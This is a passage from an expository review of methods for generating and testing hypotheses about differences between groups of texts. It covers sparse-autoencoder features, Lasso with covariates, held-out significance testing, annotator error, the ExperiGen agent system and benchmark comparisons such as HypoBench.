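Subtracting subgroup means also works badly when a researcher specifies too many covariates. Ten yes-or-no covariates can divide the texts into 1,024 subgroups, many of them nearly empty. A text alone in its subgroup equals the subgroup's mean, so it contributes nothing after the subtraction.

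### Adding products of features and covariates

For reversals, Xu and colleagues give the Lasso extra predictors, each of which is a feature's activation multiplied by a covariate. The prediction for text i is based on

ηᵢ = Σₘ βₘzᵢₘ + Σₚ δₚcᵢₚ + Σₚ Σₘ γₚₘzᵢₘcᵢₚ

where cᵢₚ is the value of covariate p. The coefficient βₘ is the feature's effect when all the covariates are zero, and γₚₘ is the amount by which covariate p changes it. The δ terms allow for differences between subgroups that have nothing to do with the features. The method ranks each feature by the largest of its β and γ coefficients, ignoring their signs, and keeps the top ones.

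In the reversal example, let c be 1 before 2011 and 0 afterwards, and let the label be 1 for group A. Linear regression without a penalty gives β = −0.42 and γ = 0.83. A text with the property is therefore 42 percentage points less likely to belong to group A in the later period and 42 points more likely in the earlier one. The feature alone has no correlation with the label, but its product with c has a correlation of 0.25, so the Lasso can select the product.

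The resulting hypothesis is still only the feature's name, with no mention of the period. A researcher has to check its direction in each subgroup before reporting it.

This method is more general than subtracting means, but it needs more data. With 256 features and three covariates, the Lasso selects from 1,027 predictors. Most of the feature-covariate products are also nearly always zero. If a feature is active on 3 percent of 2,400 texts and an unrelated covariate applies to 10 percent of them, their product will be nonzero for about seven texts, which is too few for a reliable estimate.

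### Recovering planted patterns in congressional bills

Xu and colleagues tested both methods on summaries of congressional bills that people had sorted into topics and subtopics. They divided the bills into two groups so that they knew the right answers, called reference hypotheses.

The first test used three topics in social policy and three in government and the economy. Within each topic, group A had bills on one subtopic and group B had bills on another. For example, group A's health bills might be about mental health and group B's about the drug industry. Each method could return three hypotheses, and only the three differences within social policy counted. The covariates showed whether a bill belonged to each of the three social-policy topics, but not its subtopic.

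The researchers also varied the share of group A's bills about social policy, from 50 down to 20 percent. In the reversal test, they assigned five subtopics to group A and five to group B for bills from before 2011, and swapped the subtopics for later bills. The covariate was the period, and each method returned five hypotheses.

The table shows the mean F1 between generated and reference hypotheses on held-out texts, over ten random draws. The oracle is a language model that receives examples correctly divided into the two sides of each planted difference. The random baseline receives 20 texts divided arbitrarily.

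| Method | 50% | 35% | 20% | Reversal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.79 |
| Means subtracted, with weights | 0.53 | 0.61 | 0.53 | 0.34 |
| Means subtracted, no weights | 0.41 | 0.43 | 0.38 | 0.40 |
| Feature-by-covariate products | 0.28 | 0.23 | 0.21 | 0.58 |
| Plain Lasso | 0.39 | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.36 |
| Direct prompting with covariates | 0.41 | 0.18 | 0.08 | 0.33 |
| Direct prompting without covariates | 0.33 | 0.16 | 0.09 | 0.27 |
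| Random examples | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.23 | 0.38 |

At 20 percent, the weighted method reached an F1 of 0.53, while plain Lasso did no better than random examples. Subtracting the means without using the weights gave 0.38, so both steps helped. A language model that compared the wording of the hypotheses rated the weighted method's about as highly as the oracle's, at 0.73 and 0.72. The gap in F1 between the two suggests that hypotheses with similar wording can apply to different texts.

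Direct prompting means showing 100 texts from each group to GPT-4.1 and asking for the differences. With the covariates written next to each text, it matched plain Lasso when the groups were balanced, but at 20 percent it fell well below random examples. Using fewer texts or the newer GPT-5.4 didn't consistently change the results. Direct prompting probably did badly at 20 percent because the model named the most obvious difference, which was that one group's texts were mostly about government and the economy.

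These results probably overstate the disadvantage of plain Lasso. Only the social-policy differences counted, but plain Lasso didn't have this information, so its score could fall for finding real differences in the other three topics. The weighted method had this information through its covariates, which put each of the three social-policy topics in its own subgroup and all the other bills in a fourth. The weights gave each subgroup equal influence, so social policy had three-quarters of the total weight but only half of the bills. The results show that researchers can direct the search toward subgroups they care about, which is the method's purpose, but they don't show that plain Lasso misses most true patterns.

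The test also mixes rarity with the relationship between topic and group. When social policy made up 20 percent of group A, it made up 80 percent of group B, and so half of all the bills. Topic was then strongly related to group, as state is to party in the park example.

In the reversal test, only the products clearly improved on plain Lasso, with an F1 of 0.58 against 0.36. As expected, neither version of subtracting the means did significantly better than plain Lasso. Xu and colleagues didn't compare the products with the simplest alternative, running plain Lasso on each period separately. With 1,500 bills in each period, this might have worked as well.

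The comparison with direct prompting also favors the methods that use a sparse autoencoder, because Xu and colleagues chose the autoencoder's size and sparsity by how closely the resulting hypotheses matched the right answers on validation data. A researcher with a new dataset doesn't have those answers to use in choosing the settings.

### Expert ratings on speeches and classrooms

Real datasets have no reference hypotheses, so Xu and colleagues asked experts to rate the output on two real datasets. One was the set of Congress speeches from 2005–07, with a covariate for whether a speech discussed policy or only procedure. The other contained about 10,000 excerpts of about seven and a half minutes each from elementary school math lessons. The label was how well the teacher dealt with students' mistakes, and the covariate was how well the teacher managed the class's behavior.

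Plain Lasso and the weighted method each produced ten hypotheses per dataset. The researchers matched those with similar meanings and compared the ratings of the rest, which were two per method for Congress and three per method for the classrooms. Two experts per dataset rated each hypothesis from 1 to 5 for how much it helped them understand the difference between the groups, without knowing which method had produced which list. They then rated how much a breakdown by the covariate added.

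| Dataset | Method | Unique hypotheses | Helpfulness | Value of the breakdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Congress | Plain Lasso | 2 | 2.75 | 2.50 |
| Congress | Weighted | 2 | 3.25 | 1.50 |
| Classrooms | Plain Lasso | 3 | 2.33 | 2.33 |
| Classrooms | Weighted | 3 | 3.00 | 3.50 |

Overall, the weighted method's unique hypotheses averaged 3.10 for helpfulness, and plain Lasso's averaged 2.50. Each average comes from only ten ratings, so the totals differ by only six points. The difference also depends on which hypotheses the researchers matched. For example, they matched a hypothesis about criticizing budget cuts that hurt vulnerable groups with one about the need to limit federal spending, although these positions are nearly opposite. Counting the two as unique would have added one hypothesis to each of the two short lists for Congress.

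Two of the three classroom hypotheses that only plain Lasso found were about managing the class, such as telling students to hand out papers. The weighted method instead found that better-rated teachers followed up with individual students more often, by about 21 percentage points. It also produced a hypothesis about discussing units of weight, but the frequency of these discussions hardly differed between the groups.

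For Congress, the weighted method added hypotheses about border security and the strength of the economy, but three of its ten were still about procedure, including requests for unanimous consent. Subtracting the means removes the difference between policy and procedural speeches, but not differences between the parties within procedural speeches, such as those due to the Republicans' majority.

### Choosing the covariates

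This dataset can't be used to control for which party holds the majority, because a subgroup of majority members would contain only Republicans, with nobody to compare them with. *Measuring Group Differences in High-Dimensional Choices* (Gentzkow, Shapiro and Taddy, 2016) could include majority status because its speeches run from 1873 to 2016.

Researchers can also control only for covariates that were recorded and that they thought to include. In *Exploring Sparse Autoencoders in Text-Based Causal Confounding Adjustment*, Zhong, Keith and Field (2026) try to use sparse autoencoder features as stand-ins for unrecorded confounders. They study a different problem, in which the text affects both a treatment and its outcome. For example, an article's topic may influence both whether people read it on a phone and whether they share it.

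One test used real newsgroup posts and a simulated treatment with a true effect of 2. Posts about computers were more likely to receive the treatment and had higher outcomes regardless of treatment. Without adjustment, the estimate was off by 0.15. Matching posts on selected features reduced the error to 0.03, but only about 15 percent of the treated posts had a match. Results were mixed when several topics acted as confounders at once. The approach also assumes that the text contains all the confounding information, which can't be checked from the data.

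Controlling for more variables isn't always better. Gentzkow and colleagues control for a characteristic related to both party and speech only if people wouldn't regard the resulting differences in speech as party differences. Region meets this condition, so they adjust for it. Whether to control for topic depends on whether the research question treats differences in topic as a confounder or a finding. Controlling for topic would preserve a contrast such as "death tax" and "estate tax", but it would hide the fact that one party talks about taxes more. Gentzkow and colleagues find that the parties' language diverged sharply after the early 1990s, more because the parties used different words for the same topic than because they chose different topics.

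The clearest mistake is to control for a consequence of the hypothesized property. Suppose humor attracts replies, and replies lead to retweets. Half of humorous tweets get many replies, compared with 10 percent of others. Tweets with many replies have a 60 percent chance of being widely retweeted, and the rest have a 20 percent chance, whether or not they are humorous. Overall, 40 percent of humorous tweets and 24 percent of others are widely retweeted. But among tweets with similar numbers of replies, humor makes no difference, so a method that controls for replies would discard a true and useful hypothesis. Covariates that were fixed before the text was written, such as the author's home state or the year, can't cause this problem.

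## Testing hypotheses on held-out data and in new experiments

The final test of a set of hypotheses uses the held-out texts and has five steps:

1. The researcher freezes the wording of each hypothesis, its predicted direction, and the annotator's model and prompt.
2. The annotator reads every held-out text without its label and says whether it has each property. For 20 hypotheses and the 10,000 held-out Yelp reviews, this takes 200,000 verdicts.
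3. The researcher fits one regression that predicts the label from all 20 sets of verdicts together.
4. The researcher compares each coefficient's p-value with 0.05 / 20 = 0.0025.
5. The researcher reports the size of each effect next to its significance.

Researchers can easily invalidate a held-out test by accident. Suppose "asks the reader a question" fails, and the researcher changes it to "asks the reader a question about money" and tests it again on the same headlines. Those headlines are no longer held out, because the researcher used the results on them to revise the hypothesis. Adjusting the annotator's prompt until the results improve causes the same problem.

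The fourth step is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the usual significance threshold of 0.05 by the number of hypotheses. If 20 worthless hypotheses each had an independent 5 percent chance of passing, there would be a 64 percent chance that at least one passed. With a threshold of 0.0025, that chance falls to just under 5 percent. Movva and colleagues use this threshold, and 45 of the 60 hypotheses that HypotheSAEs produced for the three real datasets passed. They count a hypothesis as passing if its coefficient differs significantly from zero in either direction, so a researcher should also check that the sign matches the prediction.

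Significance alone can mislead readers about how well a hypothesis tells the parties apart. One of the Congress hypotheses that passed, "discusses economic growth or growth rates", has a separation score of 0.01. With 12,000 held-out excerpts, a hypothesis tested by itself would need a score of at least 0.028 to pass, however common the property is. This one must have passed because the regression takes the other 19 hypotheses into account. One possible explanation is that speeches about growth often also criticize the government, which Democrats do more. Talk of growth might then lean Republican only among equally critical speeches.

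### When overlapping hypotheses both fail

In a joint regression, a hypothesis that paraphrases another gets little credit because it adds almost nothing to the prediction. Movva and colleagues chose this test because they wanted to count distinct findings. But the test can also reject both hypotheses in such a pair when either would have passed without the other.

Suppose 4,400 held-out texts have a label that is positive half the time. Two properties each occur in 880 of the texts, and each has a separation score of 0.10. They occur together in 810 texts, so 70 texts have only the first property and 70 have only the second. Tested separately, each hypothesis has a p-value of about one in ten million. In the joint regression, the estimates depend mostly on the 140 texts that have just one of the properties, and both p-values rise to about 0.22. Neither hypothesis passes, even though removing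 both would make the predictions significantly worse.

The researcher can avoid this by using the validation data to find pairs of overlapping hypotheses and keeping one from each pair before looking at the held-out data. The researcher can also plan to test each pair as a unit. Dropping one hypothesis after seeing the held-out results is riskier, because the researcher could keep whichever did better.

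### Errors by the annotator

The regression uses the annotator's verdicts, which are sometimes wrong. If the errors have nothing to do with the label, their effect is easy to calculate. Let μ₁ be the mean label of texts that really have the property and μ₀ the mean label of texts that don't. Let a be the share of the annotator's positive verdicts that are right, and b the share of its negative verdicts that are right. Then

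mean label of texts marked yes = a·μ₁ + (1 − a)·μ₀

mean label of texts marked no = (1 − b)·μ₁ + b·μ₀

Subtracting the second line from the first gives

measured separation = (a + b − 1) · (μ₁ − μ₀)

With a = 0.80 and b = 0.98, the factor is 0.78, so a true separation of 0.20 comes out as 0.156.

Annotation errors weaken the measured separation more when a property is rare. Suppose 2 percent of texts have a property, and the annotator catches 90 percent of them but also marks 3 percent of the other texts. Only 38 percent of the texts it marks have the property, and a true separation of 0.20 shrinks to 0.076. Errors of this kind make the test miss real patterns, but they can't create a separation where none exists. They can still distort the joint regression, which may attribute part of a badly annotated property's effect to an overlapping property.

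The problem is worse if the annotator guesses the label and the guess affects its verdicts. Suppose half of a set of restaurant reviews are unfavorable, and 20 percent of both the favorable and the unfavorable reviews mention that the restaurant was crowded, so mentions of crowding are unrelated to the rating. The annotator recognizes every real mention, but it also wrongly marks crowding as mentioned in 10 percent of the unfavorable reviews that don't mention it and in only 2 percent of the favorable reviews that don't.

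This annotator is right 95 percent of the time, but 56 percent of the reviews it marks are unfavorable, compared with 48 percent of the rest. This gives a false separation of 0.086. With 4,400 reviews, the standard error is about 0.017, so a worthless hypothesis would easily pass the corrected threshold. More held-out data would only make the false finding more significant.

The danger of this bias depends on how easily the annotator can guess the label. An annotator can usually tell whether a reviewer was happy and can often guess a politician's party. It is much worse at guessing which of two headlines got more clicks, so the bias is probably smaller for headlines.

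One check is to repeat the annotation with a second model and see whether the coefficients stay similar. This catches the peculiarities of one model, but two language models may share a bias. A better check is to have people annotate a sample, then compare the first model's error rates separately for each value of the label. Overall accuracy would hide the problem in the restaurant example. About 500 random reviews would be enough to reveal it, since about 400 of them would not mention crowding, and a gap between error rates of 10 and 2 percent would be more than three standard errors. People can guess the label too, so their instructions should ask them to point to the words that show the property.

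### Testing ten thousand features at once

A method that tests only 20 hypotheses needs only a mild correction for multiple testing, but it must first use some of the data to choose them. In *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data*, Jacob Carlson of Harvard University skips this selection and tests every feature of a sparse autoencoder already trained on other texts. This leaves nearly all of the new data for the test, which matters when there are only a few hundred texts.

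In Carlson's main example, an experiment, randomly chosen participants receive a piece of information, and then all participants write a response in their own words. The program runs each response through a language model and records a 1 for every autoencoder feature that activates on any token and a 0 for the rest, which gives about 10,000 yes-or-no measurements per response. For each feature, the program calculates the difference between the share of informed participants whose responses activate it and the share of the others.

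If the information affects 100 of the 10,000 features, a 5 percent threshold without a correction would flag about 495 of the 9,900 unaffected features. Even if the test also found all 100 real effects, about 83 percent of the 595 discoveries would be false.

The Bonferroni correction would make differences between groups much harder to detect here. In an experiment with 150 people in each group, a topic that about 20 percent of participants mention would need a difference of 9 percentage points to be significant if it were the only topic tested. Correcting for 20 tests raises the required difference to 14 points, and correcting for 10,000 raises it to 21.

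Carlson makes the test less strict in two ways. First, the test allows a few false discoveries. The researcher chooses a number k, and the procedure limits the probability of k or more false discoveries to, say, 5 percent. Setting k = 1 gives the usual limit on the probability of any false discovery, while k = 5 allows up to four.

Second, the test accounts for the many features that occur together. To estimate how large the differences get by chance, the program draws a random number for each text and multiplies all of that text's measurements, expressed as distances from their averages, by this number. Summing the results over all texts gives one simulated difference per feature, with no real effect behind any of them. The program records the k-th largest difference, ignoring signs, and repeats the simulation many times. The threshold is the value that the k-th largest difference exceeds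 in only 5 percent of the simulations. Because all of a text's features are multiplied by the same random number, features that occur together in the real data also rise and fall together in the simulation. Two near-duplicates therefore count as little more than one chance of error, whereas the Bonferroni correction counts them as two. If at least k features pass, the program can recalculate the threshold using mainly the features that have not passed, which may let more of them pass.

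The guarantee limits the number of false discoveries, so its usefulness depends on the total number of discoveries. If a test with k = 5 returns 100 features, four false ones would hardly matter, but if it returns six, most of them could be false. Carlson also gives a way to limit the share of discoveries that are false. With 100 discoveries and k = 5, the researcher could add the six features with the next largest differences. With 95 percent probability, at most four of the original 100 are false, so even if all six additions were false, at most 10 of the 106 would be, which is less than 10 percent.

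These results hold for large samples and small k, but the theory doesn't determine how small k must be for a given dataset. Carlson therefore suggests a placebo check. The researcher randomly assigns participants to imaginary groups and runs the same test with increasing values of k. Every discovery is then false by design, so k is too large once the test returns many discoveries relative to k.

The guarantee also covers only the features, not their names. A language model names the features that pass, and Carlson suggests reserving about 15 percent of the texts to check the names. The main score is accuracy, the share of texts on which a name and its feature agree. This is a poor choice for rare features, because if a feature is active in 3 percent of texts, a name that fits no texts at all would be 97 percent accurate. Carlson also defines precision and recall, which would reveal such a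 name. A researcher who wants to claim that the information made people talk more about politics should still annotate the responses for politics and compare the groups directly.

Carlson applies the framework to three earlier economics studies. One is a 2023 experiment by Noy and Zhang, in which participants did a short professional writing task, half of them with access to a language model. According to Carlson, the procedure automatically recovered existing findings, added detail to others and produced new ones. It takes about an hour to run on a single rented graphics processor, so other researchers can easily repeat an analysis with a different autoencoder. Researchers can also preregister their choice of autoencoder and k.

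### What a headline experiment can show

In Carlson's example, the researcher randomly assigns the information and measures what people write, so a difference in the texts is an effect of the information. In the headline data, the text itself is randomly assigned, so the experiment measures the effect of the whole headline, not of any one property of it.

This is still better than comparing headlines from unrelated articles. *Correlational estimates of language effects are biased and directionally unpredictable* compares correlational estimates with causal ones, using 7,797 Upworthy experiments and 153,787 experiments at 398 news outlets. If the bias can go either way, as the title indicates, a researcher can't assume that a correlation only exaggerates a real effect.

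To test the hypothesis that questions reduce clicks, an editor could rewrite headlines as questions and show each version to random readers. But "A Town Planted 400 Trees in One Weekend" might become "Did You Hear What a Town Did in One Weekend?" The new headline asks a question, but it also leaves out the trees. If clicks changed, either difference could be responsible. The editor can separate the two by writing all four combinations:

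| | No question | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Names the event | A Town Planted 400 Trees in One Weekend | Did You Hear That a Town Planted 400 Trees in One Weekend? |
| Withholds the event | Here Is What a Town Did in One Weekend | Did You Hear What a Town Did in One Weekend? |

Comparing the two columns shows the effect of phrasing a headline as a question while the amount of information stays about the same. The columns still differ in other ways, since both questions also address the reader as "you". No rewrite changes exactly one property, so a convincing test needs many headlines and several ways of turning each into a question. An annotator can then check which other properties changed.

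When new experiments aren't possible, researchers can try to account for the rest of the text with a statistical model. *Words That Matter* (Lemaire, Yin and Netzer, 2025) uses a model based on BERT, an older Google language model, to estimate how specific words affect reader engagement, charitable donations and crowdfunding. Any such adjustment depends on how well the model represents the other properties of the text that influence readers.

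In *Words That Work*, Batista and Ross (2024) started with over 60,000 headlines from more than 32,000 A/B tests, which randomly assign visitors to different versions. They combined language models, machine learning and psychology experiments to generate hypotheses about engagement, then tested some of them on 1,600 other A/B tests and more than 5,000 social media posts. Describing physical reactions increased engagement, while focusing on the positive side of human behavior reduced it.

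A third hypothesis was that mentioning multimedia, such as videos or GIFs, affects engagement. The effect was significant in both kinds of data, but positive in one and negative in the other. It was probably positive for headlines, since Movva and colleagues found that Upworthy headlines about videos won more often, with a separation of 0.13. A test on held-out headlines alone would have confirmed the hypothesis without showing that the effect could reverse in other data. Both of Batista and Ross's tests appear to use existing texts, so they are better evidence of how far a pattern extends than of what causes it.

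### An agent that designs its own tests

Choosing a suitable test usually takes a researcher's judgment. In *Accelerating Social Science Research via Agentic Hypothesization and Experimentation*, Sengupta, S I and colleagues (2026) give this work to two language-model agents in a system called ExperiGen. The Generator proposes hypotheses, and the Experimenter decides how to test them and can write and run its own code.

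The system works in two loops. In the outer loop, the Generator reads a summary of the dataset and the hypotheses accepted so far, and proposes a new one that is plausible and different from them. In the inner loop, the Experimenter chooses the properties to measure, the covariates to control for and the statistical test. A language model annotates properties such as whether an argument cites evidence, while code measures simple ones such as length. The Experimenter returns a p-value, an effect size and advice, and the Generator revises the hypothesis. After up to T rounds, the system adds at most one version to its hypothesis bank. If the bank gets too large, it keeps the hypotheses that differ most in meaning.

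Sengupta and colleagues illustrate the process with online debates. Longer counterarguments may change more minds, but they also tend to cite more evidence. The next test therefore controls for citations, and in this example the effect of length shrinks but remains significant. The idea for the second test depends on seeing the results of the first. Later hypotheses can also build on earlier ones. After the system had found that arguments are more persuasive when they make concessions or present a problem as a matter of degree, it generated the hypothesis that arguments persuade by widening the range of choices a person sees.

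They also found that the link between "I ask unanimous consent" and Republicans reversed in other sessions of Congress, confirming that it depends on which party holds the majority. Testing on held-out speeches from 2005–07 could not have shown this.

Repeated revision creates a multiple-testing problem. ExperiGen accepts a version only if its p-value is below the significance level divided by T, so with five rounds and a 5 percent level the threshold is 0.01. This correction is too weak for two reasons:

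- It covers only one inner loop. If the outer loop proposed 50 worthless hypotheses and each had a 5 percent chance of being accepted in some form, two or three would enter the bank.
- The Generator chooses each revision after seeing results from the same data. Suppose a hypothesis fails overall, but the Experimenter's analysis covers ten kinds of debate, and the Generator narrows the hypothesis to the most promising kind. If there is no real effect, the best of ten independent results will have a p-value below 0.01 about 10 percent of the time, but the loop counts this as a single test.

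Freezing the finished bank and testing it once on data that neither agent has used would fix both problems. Sengupta and colleagues report that data scientists who reviewed the hypotheses judged fewer than 5 percent to be false discoveries, compared with 20 to 25 percent for earlier methods. A reviewer can spot a missing covariate or an unsuitable test, but can't tell by inspection whether a well-designed analysis found a chance pattern.

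Professors with 5 to 20 years of experience also reviewed 25 of the system's hypotheses about persuasion. They rated 22 (88 percent) as moderately or strongly novel and considered 70 percent worth pursuing. Because the sample is small, the share of the system's output that such reviewers would call novel could be anywhere from about 69 to 97 percent, even if the 25 hypotheses were chosen at random.

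Sengupta and colleagues ran an A/B test with a large consumer brand, based on the system's hypotheses about what makes people sign up through an online form. Signups rose by 344 percent, with a p-value below one in a million. This is stronger evidence than any test on archived texts, because the brand acted on the hypotheses and measured what people did.

The size of the increase may be uncertain even though the p-value is small. If 1 percent of visitors signed up before the change, about 1,100 visitors per version would be enough for such a p-value, with 11 signups for the old version and 49 for the new one. The true increase could then be anywhere from about 130 to 750 percent. If the new version applied several hypotheses at once, the trial also can't show which of them worked.

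## Comparing the methods on recovery, coverage and cost

Held-out texts can show that a hypothesis is true, but not how many true patterns the method missed. To measure that, researchers need data with planted patterns. Movva and colleagues created such a test from 11,979 Wikipedia articles by giving the label 1 to articles on any of the five most common topics. A harder version used 15 topics, and a third test, built the same way, used five topics and 21,149 congressional bills.

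Each method returned as many hypotheses as there were topics. GPT-4o-mini then classified 2,000 held-out texts by whether they fit each hypothesis. A program paired each hypothesis with a different topic to maximize the total correlation between these classifications and the real topics. Because of this one-to-one pairing, a method gets little credit for describing the same topic twice. The main score is the mean F1 over the pairs. GPT-4o also compared the wording of each pair, scoring it 1 if the two were the same, 0.5 if they were related and 0 if they were distinct.

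| Method | Wiki, 5 topics: F1 / wording | Wiki, 15 topics: F1 / wording | Bills, 5 topics: F1 / wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| HypotheSAEs | 0.58 / 0.70 | 0.47 / 0.61 | 0.67 / 0.78 |
| BERTopic | 0.48 / 0.48 | 0.40 / 0.43 | 0.65 / 0.88 |
| NLParam | 0.15 / 0.30 | 0.16 / 0.34 | 0.32 / 0.50 |
| HypoGeniC | 0.15 / 0.20 | 0.12 / 0.39 | 0.25 / 0.30 |

BERTopic, which clusters embeddings into topics, comes close to HypotheSAEs and does better on the wording for bills. On Wikipedia with five topics, BERTopic returned overlapping hypotheses about state highways and none about battles. In the same test, three of NLParam's five hypotheses and two of HypoGeniC's were unrelated to any of the planted topics.

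An F1 of 0.15 is very low. If the five topics are equally common, a hypothesis that covered all of them would have a precision of 0.20 and a recall of 1 for each topic, for an F1 of 0.33. HypoGeniC is at a disadvantage in this test because only 15 percent of the articles have the label 1. Ten random articles contain one or two of these on average, and rarely two on the same topic. Always answering 0 is also right 85 percent of the time, so a perfect hypothesis about one topic raises accuracy only to about 88 percent, and HypoGeniC's score barely distinguishes it from a useless one.

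### Results on headlines, reviews and speeches

For the real datasets, where nobody knows the right answers, Movva and colleagues used each method to generate 20 hypotheses per dataset. They counted how many were significant in a joint regression on the held-out texts, and measured how well all 20 together predicted the label.

| Method | Headlines: significant / AUC | Yelp: significant / R² | Congress: significant / AUC | Significant out of 60 |
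|---|---|---|---|---|
| HypotheSAEs | 15 / 0.69 | 15 / 0.76 | 15 / 0.70 | 45 |
| NLParam | 5 / 0.66 | 11 / 0.58 | 8 / 0.65 | 24 |
| BERTopic | 1 / 0.62 | 12 / 0.65 | 10 / 0.64 | 23 |
| HypoGeniC | 3 / 0.65 | 12 / 0.78 | 5 / 0.68 | 20 |

HypotheSAEs produces about twice as many significant hypotheses as any other method, but its lead in prediction is much smaller. On Congress, it produces three times as many as HypoGeniC, yet its AUC is only 0.02 higher. This is probably because HypoGeniC captures much of the same information in overlapping hypotheses, which are less likely to be significant in a joint regression. The extra significant hypotheses are therefore useful mainly to researchers who want many distinct ideas to follow up, rather than predictions.

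The count also favors methods that use the Lasso, because the Lasso selects features for what each adds to the others. But BERTopic's hypotheses went through the same kind of selection and did much worse, so the Lasso can't explain the whole difference.

On Yelp, HypoGeniC predicted slightly better than HypotheSAEs, partly because its strongest hypotheses nearly restate the star rating. HypotheSAEs led on headlines, with an unrounded AUC of 0.693 compared with 0.660 for NLParam. The choice of test headlines probably doesn't explain this gap, because an AUC near 0.67 has a margin of error of about 0.016 with 4,400 held-out pairs. But this margin doesn't include the variation between repeated runs of the same method.

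### Why cost grows with the data

The table gives the time and cost of generating hypotheses for Congress at OpenAI's prices in January 2025.

| Method | Training texts | Minutes | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERTopic | 114,000 | 3 | $0.19 |
| HypotheSAEs | 114,000 | 18 | $1.29 |
| HypoGeniC | 20,000 | 575 | $11.02 |
| NLParam | 20,000 | 905 | $69.92 |

HypoGeniC and NLParam need more computation because they run a language model on every training text to score their hypotheses. With a bank of 20 hypotheses, HypoGeniC makes about 200,000 predictions for 20,000 texts and would make over a million for 114,000.

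HypotheSAEs needs about 12,000 annotations for 20 hypotheses, however many texts there are. Movva and colleagues estimate that either of the slower methods would take 78 hours on 200,000 Yelp reviews, compared with about 20 minutes for HypotheSAEs.

On small datasets, however, HypoGeniC needs fewer calls than HypotheSAEs. With 200 training texts, HypoGeniC makes about 2,000 predictions, while HypotheSAEs makes 12,000 annotations. By this count, the two methods need the same number of calls at about 1,200 texts. These counts don't depend on API prices, which have changed since January 2025.

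### How fair the comparison was

Movva and colleagues ran the competing methods themselves, which always leaves room for doubt about the settings. In some ways they were generous. They allowed each method up to 50 times the cost and time of their own, and the cap of 20,000 training texts is 100 times what Zhou and colleagues used for HypoGeniC. In other ways HypotheSAEs had an advantage:

- HypoGeniC uses one model for everything, by default GPT-4o-mini, so this smaller model wrote its hypotheses. The other methods used GPT-4o for this step.
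- The planted patterns were all topics, which suits the embeddings behind HypotheSAEs and BERTopic.
- Movva and colleagues had adjusted the naming step to the known Wikipedia topics.

In a second comparison, Sengupta and colleagues ran HypoGeniC and HypotheSAEs with the open model Qwen3-32B as baselines for their own system, ExperiGen, so they had no obvious reason to favor either baseline. GPT-4o then applied the hypotheses. For each method, they report the better of two ways of predicting, a prompt or a logistic regression. The table shows percent accuracy, and its last column gives the results for GPT-4o reasoning step by step without hypotheses.

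| Task | HypoGeniC | HypotheSAEs | No hypotheses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine or fictitious hotel review | 76.0 | 62.9 | 65.0 |
| Headline with more clicks | 63.2 | 61.9 | 68.2 |
| Signs of stress in Reddit posts | 64.2 | 60.9 | 63.4 |
| Text by a person or a language model | 87.0 | 76.9 | 79.0 |
| More persuasive argument | 93.0 | 87.1 | 83.2 |
| Party of a speaker in Congress | 72.6 | 73.9 | 73.7 |

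HypoGeniC is ahead on the first five tasks, which have fewer than 1,000 examples each. HypotheSAEs leads only on Congress, where both had 40,000 training speeches, and its lead of 1.3 points is within sampling error for 5,000 test speeches. Dataset size could explain much of the reversal, since a sparse autoencoder can't learn many features from a few hundred texts. A problem for both methods is that GPT-4o did about as well or better on headlines and speeches without any hypotheses (last column).

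ExperiGen scored highest on all six tasks, including 70 percent on headlines and 79.4 percent on Congress. These results also come from the system's own developers.

No one appears to have published a rerun of these comparisons with the frontier models of 2026, or with thousands of texts in one long prompt. The closest evidence is Xu and colleagues' test on congressional bills, where GPT-5.4 didn't consistently improve on GPT-4.1 when asked directly for the differences between two groups of texts. Stronger models might still help the methods that rely on them most. When Sengupta and colleagues replaced Qwen3-32B with OpenAI's o3 as ExperiGen's Generator, accuracy on texts from other sources rose by 2.1 points for hotel reviews and 4.4 for headlines. The size of these gains is uncertain, because Sengupta and colleagues report 71 percent accuracy for the original model on reviews in this experiment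 but about 85 percent elsewhere for what seems to be the same setup.

The number of groups being compared may also matter. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) compares groups of responses written by different language models. Hypotheses from sparse autoencoder features held up more often than those from prompted language models with many groups, but about equally often with two. The prompted models worked from summaries or clusters of the responses, which may have left out details.

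### Recovery as the patterns get harder

In the Wikipedia and bills tests, each planted pattern was a single topic, and the labels contained no noise. *HypoBench* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) varies the difficulty. The benchmark, revised in February 2026, has seven real tasks, such as detecting fictitious reviews, and five synthetic ones, with 194 datasets in total. Three of its five developers also worked on HypoGeniC. *HypoBench* tests no method that uses a sparse autoencoder, and its four language models date from 2024 and early 2025.

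On the real tasks, HypoGeniC with Alibaba's Qwen-2.5-72B averaged 77.8 percent accuracy on texts from a different source or domain than the training texts. With the same model, a single prompt with labeled examples averaged 74.5 percent, and the single-rule loop of Qiu and colleagues averaged 70.5 percent. The model reached 60.1 percent with neither examples nor hypotheses. A small Llama model fine-tuned on the training texts scored 77.3 percent, about the same as HypoGeniC. But on new texts from the original source, it reached 84.7 percent, 8.7 points more than the best hypotheses. Those texts may contain patterns that the hypotheses miss, but the real tasks can't show which ones.

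For the synthetic tasks, a simple statistical model determines the label from hidden features, and a language model then works the features into a text. In one task, the text describes a student, and the rule might be that students with an A in math and at least one publication get into college. Liu and colleagues make the task harder in five ways:

- They flip up to 30 percent of the labels.
- They raise the number of features that matter, up to 20.
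- They make the outcome depend on combinations of up to four features.
- They add up to ten irrelevant features.
- They imply the features in running text instead of stating them.

They measure recovery as

discovery rate = (share of true features found) × (mean correctness of the stated relationships)

If ten features matter, and a method finds six and describes their effects with 80 percent accuracy, its discovery rate is 0.60 × 0.80 = 0.48. GPT-4o judges whether features match and how accurately their effects are described. In a check of feature matching on 100 pairs, it agreed with people 89 percent of the time, and two people agreed with each other 92 percent of the time. The measure has no penalty for false hypotheses, so a method could raise its score by listing more hypotheses.

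In the easiest setting, HypoGeniC's discovery rate was 93.8 percent with a version of Llama trained on the output of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, and 75 percent with GPT-4o-mini. These rates fell to 40 and 36.2 percent with noisier labels, and to 38.3 and 41.7 percent with irrelevant features. Combinations of two features caused little difficulty, but with combinations of four, the best model's discovery rate was only 38.8 percent. This is unsurprising, because HypoGeniC writes hypotheses from ten texts at a time, and four yes-or-no features have 16 combinations.

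Small differences between these scores mean little. Several scores for easy settings are multiples of one sixteenth, which suggests that each is an average over only a few cases.

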